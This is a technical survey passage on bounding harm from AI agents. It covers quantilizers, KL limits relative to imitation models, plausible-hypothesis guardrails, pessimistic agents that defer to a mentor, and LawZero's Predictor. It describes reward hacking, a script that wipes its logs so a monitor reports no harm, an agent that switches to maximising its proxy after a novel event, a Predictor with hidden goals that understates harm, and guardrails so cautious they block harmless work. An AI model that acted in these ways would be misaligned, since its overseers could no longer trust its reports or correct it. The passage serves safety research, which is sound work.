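The density-ratio bound depends on the single candidate that the AI favours most, relative to the base. Another bound uses the whole distribution. Write *S* for the AI's distribution and *r* for the density ratio *S*(*a*)/*D*(*a*), and suppose the AI chooses only candidates that the base could produce. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared distance of the ratio from 1:

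χ² = E_D[(*r* − 1)²].

The AI's expected harm is the average of *r* × *c* under the base, so its extra harm is E_D[(*r* − 1)*c*]. Because *r* averages to 1 under the base, subtracting a constant from *c* changes nothing, and

E_S[*c*] − E_D[*c*] = E_D[(*r* − 1)(*c* − E_D[*c*])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

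E_S[*c*] ≤ E_D[*c*] + √(χ² × Var_D(*c*)),

where Var_D(*c*) is the variance of the true cost under the base.

For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/*q* − 1, or 9 when *q* = 0.1. In the coding example, the variance of the harm is 999, so the bound on expected harm is 1 + √(9 × 999), or about 96. This is much worse than the density-ratio bound of 10, because one rare disaster makes the variance large. If every change instead did about 100 units of harm, with a standard deviation of 5, the density-ratio bound would be 1,000 units and the chi-squared bound only 115. The chi-squared bound also holds when some outputs have negative harm, so it covers hidden benefits. However, the designer must know how much the true harm varies under the base, and a log of past outputs without the disaster will understate that variation.

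Huang and colleagues use a closely related number, the coverage coefficient, which equals 1 + χ². They study methods that pick an answer using a model's samples and a proxy whose average squared error under the model is ε². For any such method, and any coverage coefficient *C* of 16 or more that a policy could have, there is a true reward and a proxy for which the method gets at least ¼√(*C* × ε²) less true reward than some policy whose coefficient is at most *C*. A better proof therefore could not remove the square root, because outputs far from what the model normally produces are hard for any of these methods to evaluate reliably.

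Some measures of closeness give much weaker protection. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A system within 1% of the base by this measure can produce the destructive change 1% of the time, even if the base never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when an agent maximises its proxy under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the base are ones that maximise the proxy, even if the base is perfectly safe.

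### Plans with many steps

An agent that takes six steps can quantilize each step or the whole plan. If it uses *q* = 0.1 at each step, the density ratios multiply and can reach 10⁶ for the whole sequence. Suppose that six edits together wipe a company's backups exactly when all six are in the top tenth by test score. The base produces such a sequence once in a million times. Quantilizing each step produces one every time, while quantilizing the whole plan at *q* = 0.1 produces one at most once in 100,000 times.

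The safer agent, which quantilizes whole plans, is also less useful. If each step's score is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a plan's score is the sum of its steps' scores, this agent averages about 70 per step, compared with 95 for an agent that quantilizes each step separately.

If each step does separate harm and these harms add up, quantilizing each step still keeps the total harm to at most 10 times the base's. But the harm often comes from the combination of steps. For example, a language model writes a computer virus one short piece of text at a time, and each piece is ordinary by itself.

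Markov decision processes allow a compromise. Suppose that hidden harm adds up over the states an agent visits, and let *Z*(*s*) be the share of its time that it spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time at the edge of a ditch and the agent spends 1%, the agent does ten times as much harm there, however many steps it took to arrive. The largest ratio of the agent's *Z*(*s*) to the base's over all states takes the place of 1/*q* in the earlier proof. If the base's expected hidden harm is at most η, the best guarantee comes from the policy that maximises

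average proxy reward − η × largest ratio.

An algorithm can compute this policy in polynomial time. With the usual discounting, the policy needs to depend only on the current state, though it may have to randomise. The main difficulty is that the state must contain everything relevant to harm. For example, if deleting a file is harmless while a backup exists, the state must record whether there is one.

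*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, using the chi-squared divergence. Its central theorem guarantees an improvement in the unknown true reward if the proxy is correlated with that reward under the base policy. Agents trained with a penalty based on this divergence did better on the true reward than agents trained with the usual penalty on individual action choices. The tests used several simulated environments built to provoke reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

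Random choice also helps when the reward signal is faulty in a few states, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses. Suppose one of 100 states may report a false reward, and 10 of the 100 appear to give a reward of at least 0.9 out of 1. An agent that picks the state with the highest reported reward may get a true reward of zero. If it picks one of the 10 at random and stays there, its average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The guarantee is much weaker when the agent cannot stay in a good state, because even a good policy may then spend little time in states with high rewards.

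### Experiments

Carey ran an early test of quantilizers in 2019, using three games with altered rewards. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley to a finish line, and the proxy was how far right the car was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must move forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied recordings of 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores.

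Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got more true reward than these agents in every game. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

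Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is generous given these results. The theory gave a guarantee only for Pinball, which was not the game where quantilizers did best. The theory also assumes exact access to the base distribution, while these networks learned from samples. The top tenth of 380 games is only 38. The experiment supports the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximising, but it is weak evidence that quantilizing is worth the extra effort over imitation.

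Later tests with language models mostly use relatives of the quantilizer. Huang and colleagues used best-of-*N* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy first rose above the base model's, then fell as *N* grew, even though the proxy score kept rising. Their method uses a chi-squared penalty and accepts or rejects samples to stay near the base model, and its accuracy levelled off instead of falling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also modifies best-of-*N*, subtracting a penalty from the proxy score that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. These tests measure correctness rather than harm, but they show the same pattern of heavier selection making real performance worse.

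*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the density ratio more directly. For each output, the method takes the smaller of the new model's probability and β times the trusted model's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising β moves the result from nearly the trusted model to nearly the new one. The method sets β using labelled outputs from the trusted model.

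In one test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the limit, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's rules. With it, the researchers could control the rate of violations. A loose limit, which tolerated violation rates above 60%, also gave slightly better sequences because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such rates are acceptable for failed designs in a simulation but would be too high for actions like deleting a database.

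### Is a quantilizer just a limited optimiser?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is little more than an optimiser limited to plans of at most log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is 3.3 bits for *q* = 0.1 and about 20 for *q* = 10⁻⁶. If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, a plan that takes *n* bits to write has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with *q* of about 2⁻ⁿ can do about as well as the best *n*-bit plan. Conversely, an optimiser could search a numbered list of random samples from the base. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the optimiser can specify one by its number using about *n* bits. The critics conclude that if limiting the length of an optimiser's output would not make it safe, quantilizing will not either.

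This equivalence concerns only how well the two systems do on the proxy, not how much harm they do. It also ignores a constant number of extra bits, which could easily be more than 3.3. More importantly, it depends on a base of random programs, in which a plan's probability depends on its length and not on whether a sensible person would consider it. If the base is engineers' edits instead, a quantilizer cannot choose something no engineer would do, but an optimiser with a short output still can. The critics do have a point when *q* is tiny, because with *q* = 2⁻⁴⁰ a quantilizer could be certain to carry out a plan that the base produces about once in a trillion attempts.

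An older worry is that an agent that settles for a good enough result might build a maximiser to do its work, since that would be an easy way to get such a result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the base rarely does, even when building a maximiser would score very well. This answer depends on the base, and it is weaker if the base consists of people who regularly hand their work to powerful AI agents.

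### Finding a safe base

A quantilizer can multiply the expected harm from its base distribution by up to 1/*q*, so the base distribution has to be safer than the final system needs to be. If one employee in 10,000 would steal the customer database, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that imitates the employees could steal it up to 1% of the time.

Prinster and colleagues reply that any existing policy can serve as the base if its risk is no higher than the user is willing to accept. Users who know little can set a loose limit and get a weak guarantee. This works well for common and moderate harms, because a company can count how often its current system makes false claims or breaks a build, but it helps less with disasters. To keep the probability of a catastrophe below one in a billion with *q* = 0.01, the base policy's probability of causing one must be below one in 100 billion, and no record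 of past behaviour is long enough to confirm that.

Random behaviour can be an unsafe base even though it has no goal. The theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers whose base is uniform over the available outcomes, among other decision rules. If most of the outcomes open to an agent involve gaining power, a uniform base gives those outcomes most of the probability, and a quantilizer can raise that probability further. Human behaviour is a better candidate because people already avoid most of the terrible things they could do, but an AI can only learn an approximation of it.

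### When the base is only an imitation

Companies usually train language models to earn a proxy reward while staying close to a base model that imitates human text. They measure closeness by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the new model's outputs. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats from its base. A KL limit is looser than a limit on the density ratio itself. A model allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats could always do something that its base model does only once in 485 million attempts.

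If the base never does something, a model with finite KL divergence from the base never does it either. Cohen and colleagues show that this protection can disappear when the base is an imitation. Suppose engineers never delete records, but an imitation trained on their work gives deletion a probability of 0.1% because the training data was too limited to rule it out. By the measure used in training, the imitation is very close to the engineers. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the engineers, because the agent sometimes deletes records and the engineers never do.

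The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues suggests that the leftover probability matters, because it is not spread thinly over countless strange actions. They consider an ideal imitator that gives some probability to every computable account of how people behave, with more for accounts that take less code. Any account that fits the data so far has a variant in which the person starts doing whatever earns the most proxy reward after some new kind of event. The variant needs only a little more code, so its prior probability is not much lower. It also fits the data equally well, because the event has never happened.

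Suppose it takes 20 extra bits of code to describe a person who switches permanently to maximising the proxy reward after a simple event that has never happened before. The imitator must then give that switch a probability of at least about one in a million. An agent can wait for the event and make the switch itself. This adds about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, only once, and the agent can then maximise the proxy reward for the rest of its existence. More training data makes this harder only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely slow.

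They looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and its reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The agent used most of its budget early on, after which staying silent used little more because Mixtral gave continued silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the original model's conversations over those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

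Probably fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The 10-nat agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats away from real people, though within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, which shows that behaviour can change a lot even when the average divergence per word is low. Still, silence is a mild failure, and the theorem's practical importance depends on whether reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple, which the experiment did not test. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, and real models may generalise differently.

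A quantilizer's bound relative to the imitation remains valid, but the argument undermines the assumption that the imitation is as safe as the people it imitates. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 over whole plans would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million switch to at most one in 100,000, so a strict limit still helps a great deal. The danger is greatest with large KL budgets, or with limits that apply separately to each of many steps.

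Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible accounts of how the trusted person behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one account gives deletion a probability of 1% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true account is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A limit on how far a system departs from the imitator, measured by either KL divergence or density ratios, is then also a limit on how far it departs from the person.

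The drawback is that the system may ask for help often, especially at first, although the theory shows that it asks less over time. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible accounts, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this when a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the group might miss the same possibility.

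## Weighing hypotheses to bound the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues reverse the cautious imitator's rule and apply it to harm. Their system keeps many hypotheses about the world and gives each candidate the highest probability of harm that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. A guardrail then rejects the candidate if that probability exceeds a threshold. The method requires data that carry information about harm, but it doesn't require a trusted base distribution or a written rule for what counts as harm.

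Suppose a coding agent wants to run a clean-up script on a folder and has three hypotheses about what the folder holds. The posterior probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data so far under that hypothesis.

| The folder holds | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| scratch files | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
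| drafts with backups | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| the live database | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.042. A guardrail that compares this average to a threshold of 0.05 lets the script run. But if the folder holds the live database, the chance of harm is 0.60, about 14 times the average.

### When the data are independent

In the easiest case, observations are independent draws from the same process, and each hypothesis describes a different process. The posterior of the correct hypothesis then approaches 1 as data accumulate. Each observation raises its log odds against any given rival, on average, by the KL divergence between the two. For example, if a test fails 10% of the time and a rival hypothesis predicts 20%, the divergence is about 0.037 nats, so moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes around 190 observations.

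In this case the guardrail can use the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm. In the example that is the live database, so the guardrail estimates the chance of harm at 0.60 and blocks the script. To see why this works, write *P* for a posterior and *h* for a chance of harm. Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior,

*P*(true) × *h*(chosen) ≥ *P*(chosen) × *h*(chosen) ≥ *P*(true) × *h*(true).

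The first step holds because no hypothesis has a higher posterior than the true one, and the second holds because the guardrail chose the hypothesis with the largest product. Dividing by *P*(true) shows that the chance of harm under the chosen hypothesis is at least as high as under the true one.

The weakness is that the bound holds only once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. The theorem guarantees that this happens eventually, but not when, and the agent cannot check whether it has happened yet. A real agent's data are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

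### When they are not

If the observations are not independent, the posterior may never concentrate on the correct hypothesis, because another hypothesis can fit everything the agent has seen equally well and still give different predictions for actions it has not tried. But the posterior probability of the correct hypothesis is unlikely to fall very far, which is enough to bound the probability of harm.

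Let *W* be 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, an observation *z* changes it to

*W*(new) = Σ *P*(*j*) × *P*ⱼ(*z*) / [*P*(true) × *P*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*z*)],

where the sum runs over all hypotheses *j*, and *P*ⱼ(*z*) is the probability that *j* gave to *z*. To find the average of *W*(new), multiply by the real probability of each *z*, which is *P*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*z*), and add up. This factor cancels the one in the denominator. What remains on top is a sum of probabilities that cannot exceed 1, so the average is at most 1/*P*(true), which is the old *W*.

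A quantity that never rises on average is a *supermartingale*. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share on which nobody can expect to make money. Such a share has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, because otherwise an investor could buy it at the start, sell at that point and profit on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, is the general form of this bound. For *W*, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

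No general argument can improve much on this bound. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.001 and gives the first observation a 5% chance of being 1, while its only rival gives it a 100% chance. After that, both predict fair coin flips forever. If the first observation is 1, which happens 5% of the time, the posterior of the true hypothesis drops to about 0.00005. No later data can raise it, because the two hypotheses then make the same predictions.

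Two bounds on harm follow. For the weaker one, note that *P*(true) × *h*(true) is one of the products in the last column of the table, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Dividing by *P*(true), which is at least δ × prior(true), gives

*h*(true) ≤ largest product / [δ × prior(true)].

The stronger bound uses a set of plausible hypotheses. With all hypotheses ranked from highest posterior to lowest, the set contains each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of itself and those ranked above it. That total is never more than 1, so every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is in the set. Therefore, if α is smaller than δ × prior(true), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is in the set at all times, and the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set assigns is an upper bound on the true probability.

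With α = 0.04, the live-database hypothesis stays in the set because its posterior, 0.05, is above the minimum of 0.04 × 1. The bound is then 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the script. With α = 0.1, the minimum rises to 0.1, so that hypothesis drops out. The drafts hypothesis stays in because its posterior, 0.25, is above its minimum of 0.1 × 0.95. The bound is then 0.02, and the guardrail allows the script.

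The lower figure comes with a weaker guarantee. If each hypothesis had a prior of 1/3, α = 0.04 would correspond to a δ just above 0.12, so the bound would hold with a probability of about 88%. For α = 0.1, that probability is only about 70%. This is lower than the 95% posterior probability that the folder is something other than the live database because the 70% holds whichever of the three hypotheses is true, while the 95% depends on the prior being a good one. At the same two levels of δ, the weak bound gives 0.75 and 0.30.

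Both bounds hold for every candidate script at once. They can fail only if the posterior probability of the true hypothesis falls too low, which does not depend on which scripts the agent considers. An agent can therefore search through a million scripts for one that passes without weakening the guarantee, provided that the guardrail computes the bound exactly.

### The cost of a small prior

Three hypotheses with equal priors are a very favorable case. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.001 and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The weak bound then multiplies the largest product by 20,000. In the example that gives 600, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To certify that the chance of harm is at most 1%, no hypothesis could have a product above 0.0000005.

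The plausible-set bound can never exceed 1, but it becomes very conservative. When the leading hypothesis has a posterior of 0.70, a set with α = 0.00005 can contain about 7,000 hypotheses, and any one of them can block the script. Computing the bound also requires finding them all, and Bengio and colleagues note that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

### An exploding bandit

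Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and learns about their rewards from the results. Each of the 10 arms had a known list of ten zeros and ones, and one more list of the same length was hidden from the agent. An arm's average reward was the number of places where its list and the hidden list both had a 1, and each reward also included random noise. At the start, the agent considered all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely.

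If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, and pulling an arm whose average equaled the limit caused an explosion half the time. The agent favored arms with high expected rewards, so its objective conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several thresholds.

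One guardrail used the true probability of an explosion, which a real guardrail would not know. It had almost no deaths with a low threshold but many with a threshold of 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion overall. Another guardrail used the probability of an explosion averaged over the posterior. It had no deaths at low thresholds and frequent deaths at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the first.

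The results for the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little, even when the threshold was high. With α near 1, it rejected little and the agent often died. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 0.1, the agent died early enough to reduce it. With α between these extremes, the plausible set did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α, although the data here were not independent.

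These results do not show that looking for the most cautious hypothesis is better than averaging, but the test favoured averaging. The researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which guaranteed that the average was correct overall. The plausible set should help most when the prior is poor, which the experiment did not test.

The researchers also measured how tight the bound was, in another 10,000 episodes where the agent chose arms at random and nothing exploded. The theory guarantees that the estimate is at least the true chance of harm with probability 1 − α/prior, which here is 1 − 1,024α. This is negative for any α above about 0.001. At larger values, the estimate was still high enough much more often than the guarantee required, but this was because of the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For arms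 with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

Even this small problem has a prior of about 0.001 for each hypothesis, so 95% confidence again requires an α of about 0.00005. That is close to the end of the range in these tests where the agent is useless.

### An agent that respects precedent

These guardrails learn about harm from data. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can avoid a disaster even if its data include nothing about harm. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and has a posterior over models of its environment. At each step, it collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest (maximin).

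Such an agent would try almost nothing new on its own, so it has a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust. To decide whether to let the mentor act, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It hands over control if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

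The safety proof concerns an event *E* that has never happened, such as the deletion of the customer database. Suppose the agent's set of models includes a copy of the true model with one change, which is that if *E* ever happens, all later rewards are zero. The copy and the true model predict the same data until then, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its starting value, *c*. If the copy is among the models the agent considers, any action that triggers *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another action or asks the mentor. The supermartingale argument shows that the posterior of the true model, and so that of the copy, is unlikely to fall too low. The probability that the agent never causes *E* before the mentor does is at least

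1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the prior of the true model. The result covers every event that a program can recognise within a set computing budget, so the designers do not need to know which events to worry about.

The guarantee can require extreme caution. If *c* and *w* are both 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs β = 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can act alone at first, and the posterior after this period can serve as the new prior. If that raises *w* to 0.5, β = 0.999975 is enough. The initial period helps with *w* but not with *c*, because the copy and the true model fit the mentor's data equally well.

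Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. They give an example where the mentor flips a fair coin at each step to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is. So the agent can improve on familiar behaviour while avoiding unprecedented events.

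The proofs assume that the true model is in the agent's set, that the mentor's behaviour is in a similar set, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They do not establish how long the learning takes. The mentor must never cause the disaster, but does not have to recognise it coming. This is an advantage over systems where a person watches and intervenes, since a person can easily miss the danger in a long and unfamiliar series of actions.

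### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result from an agent that averages over its hypotheses instead of planning for the worst one. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, for some large *L*. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and a great deal to lose.

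If the agent gives probability *p* to a reward of −*L* at every step from now on, the value it expects is at most

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*.

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or less, which happens if *p* is at least 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

Like the ideal imitator's prior, the agent's prior covers everything a program can simulate, in a broad sense, and favours short programs. For any simple event, a fairly short program describes a world that becomes terrible when the event first occurs. No past data can count against such a world while the event is still new. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

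*L* ≥ 2^(*K* + *C*),

where *C* is a constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 result, this guarantee has no probability of failure and does not depend on how complicated the true environment is.

A single precedent may not be enough to let the agent cause the event either. The agent can cause the *n*th occurrence only if *n* × log₂²(*n* + 1) exceeds *L*/2^(*K* + *C*). If that ratio is 1,000, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences.

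To learn from its mentors, the agent also lets one of them act for periods that start at random and become rarer over time. At step *t*, a period begins with probability *t*^(−1/3), and its length grows with the logarithm of *t*. If the agent discounts each later step by 10%, these periods take up at most about 31% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion. Over *T* steps, the number of steps on which the agent does clearly worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3). The 2020 paper did not give such a rate.

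There is also a limit on how often the mentors must step in for safety. The expected number of times is at most

*L* / (1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*),

where γ is the discount factor. With *L* = 999, γ = 0.9 and a prior *w* of 0.001, that is about 69,000 times over the agent's whole life. A modest prior costs little here because only its logarithm matters. But every extra bit in the description of the event doubles the required *L*, and with it this limit. If it takes 100 bits to recognise the deletion of a customer database from the agent's raw inputs, *L* must be above 10³⁰ and the limit on interventions no longer means anything in practice. How many bits real disasters take is an open question, and the answer largely decides whether the theorem is useful.

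### If the truth is missing from the prior

All of these proofs assume that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair, but a system considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never settle, and the system is sometimes almost certain of one wrong hypothesis and sometimes almost certain of the other.

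With independent data, the posterior usually settles on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a hypothesis can predict nearly all ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare danger. A safer approach is to include every hypothesis that a computer could represent, as Ebtekar and Cohen do. The truth is then very likely to be included, but its prior may be tiny, which makes the guarantees of Bengio and colleagues very weak. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, either. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong without describing the whole world, but they leave this as an open problem.

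### Harmless actions that look dangerous

A hypothesis can fit all the data and still make harmless actions look dangerous. For example, if nobody has yet run a script in a new programming language, the hypothesis that the first one will destroy the company's data fits the past as well as the truth does. More data will not lower its odds relative to the truth unless someone runs such a script. If its prior is high enough to put it in the plausible set, the guardrail will keep blocking the script.

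This overcaution is hard to remove because the safety proofs depend on it. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids disasters only because it gives weight to models in which unprecedented events are catastrophic, and such models exist for good events as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent cannot bring about a simple kind of outcome that requires more skill than its mentors have, even if the outcome would be excellent. This seriously limits the use of such agents for making discoveries.

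The usual reply is to have a mentor demonstrate that the action is safe. If an engineer runs a script in the new language and nothing bad happens, the data refute the alarming hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a mentor, but they do not bound how much useful activity their guardrail would block. Demonstrations work well for a company's ordinary work, where engineers can show most kinds of action with modest effort, but less well for actions people cannot perform themselves.

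### Computing the bound

Computing exact posteriors is infeasible for any realistic set of hypotheses, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them, with most of the computation done before the agent runs. They point to earlier successes with causal structures and with some hard inference problems in language models. Each time the agent acts, the guardrail must also find the plausible hypothesis that gives the highest probability of harm. If the search misses it, the estimate will be too low and the guardrail could allow a harmful action.

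Approximation also undermines the bound's appeal, which is that it holds for every candidate script at once. If the estimate is wrong for one script in a million, an agent that searches a million scripts may find it. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit such errors, but they do not have an answer. A safety margin helps only if the designer knows how large the errors can be among the scripts the agent searches.

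### Harm recorded and harm done

An agent learns about harm from records such as logs, complaints and labels. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one predicts whether harm happens and the other predicts whether the records will show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. The agent therefore can't learn from accurate records, however many it sees, that people care about the harm and not about the record.

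The problem is worse when the records are wrong. Suppose a script wipes the database and the log of its own actions, and the monitor reports that nothing is wrong. If the hypothesis about real harm gave that report a 1% chance and the hypothesis about recorded harm gave it 100%, the odds against the correct hypothesis grow a hundredfold. The system learns that wiping the log makes a script safe. The theorem does not prevent this, because it assumes that the data come from the true hypothesis, and here they do not.

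Bengio and colleagues have a partial remedy. Before the first failure, a plausible set with a small enough α very probably contains both hypotheses. If the hypothesis about real harm also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This protection depends on catching that first attempt and on the records having been accurate to begin with. If reviewers have always overlooked a certain kind of damage, the hypothesis about real harm has been losing probability from the start.

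### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero planned to start from open-source models and estimate how likely an agent's actions are to cause harm, so that the system could block risky ones. At the launch, Bengio said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

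LawZero's formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026, centres on a neural network called the Predictor, which learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements written in ordinary language. A second network can propose intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Separate code uses these estimates to decide whether to release an answer.

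The design addresses the gap between records and reality by storing most text as a claim that somebody made, such as "the monitoring system reported no data loss". It treats "no data was lost" as an unknown fact that may or may not explain the claim. A guardrail can then query the network about the loss itself. Whether a network trained this way would answer such queries correctly is uncertain, especially in fields where it has seen few directly verified facts. The paper assumes that it would and leaves the assumption to be tested by experiment. It sets out requirements for sorting claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm.

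The 2026 design is less cautious than the earlier bounds in one respect, because its Predictor approximates an average over hypotheses rather than using the most alarming plausible one. In the example with the clean-up script, a perfect Predictor would put the chance of harm at 0.042. The paper allows for safety margins to cover approximation errors, but it measures safety against the posterior rather than the truth. If there is too little data to show that the folder holds the live database, the resulting loss counts as an honest mistake, which the safety case does not cover.

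The main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals that understates harm on purpose. It states that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. *R* may be small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which few possible Predictors would give. *C* may be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures *R* or *C*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case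 that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

Rob Wiblin noted in an April 2026 interview with Bengio that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. The concern about timing is hard to dismiss if the guardrail has to match the most capable agents, because training systems of that size is very expensive. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero in September 2026, partly for computing power. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the guardrail as still under construction.

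## Calibrating caution on labelled harm

People often recognise harm that they could not have described in advance. For example, an engineer who reviews a change after it has run can usually tell whether it did damage. A company can therefore limit harm without modelling it. It collects cases, has people label the harmful ones, and sets the system's level of caution to keep the rate of harm below a target. This method doesn't require a prior over hypotheses or a trusted base distribution.

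### Choosing a threshold from past cases

Suppose a classifier gives a risk score to each change that a coding agent proposes. The agent runs the changes that score below a threshold and hands the rest to an engineer. Handing a change over is the agent's *fallback action*, which the designers presume is safe. *Calibration* means setting the threshold using labelled cases.

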